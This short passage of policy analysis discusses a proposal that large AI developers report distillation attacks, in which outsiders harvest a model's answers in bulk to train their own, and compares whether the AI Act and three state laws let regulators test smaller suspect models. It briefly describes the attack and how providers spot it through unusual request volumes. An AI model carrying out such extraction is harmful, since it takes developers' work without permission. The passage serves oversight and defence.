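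Anthropic's proposal would have large developers report distillation attacks, in which outsiders collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own. The model's provider is best placed to notice an attack because it can see an unusual volume of requests from one customer. A regulator who received such a report could test the model suspected of being trained this way, whatever its training compute, but only if the law let the regulator examine models below the threshold. The AI Act allows this, but the three state laws do not.
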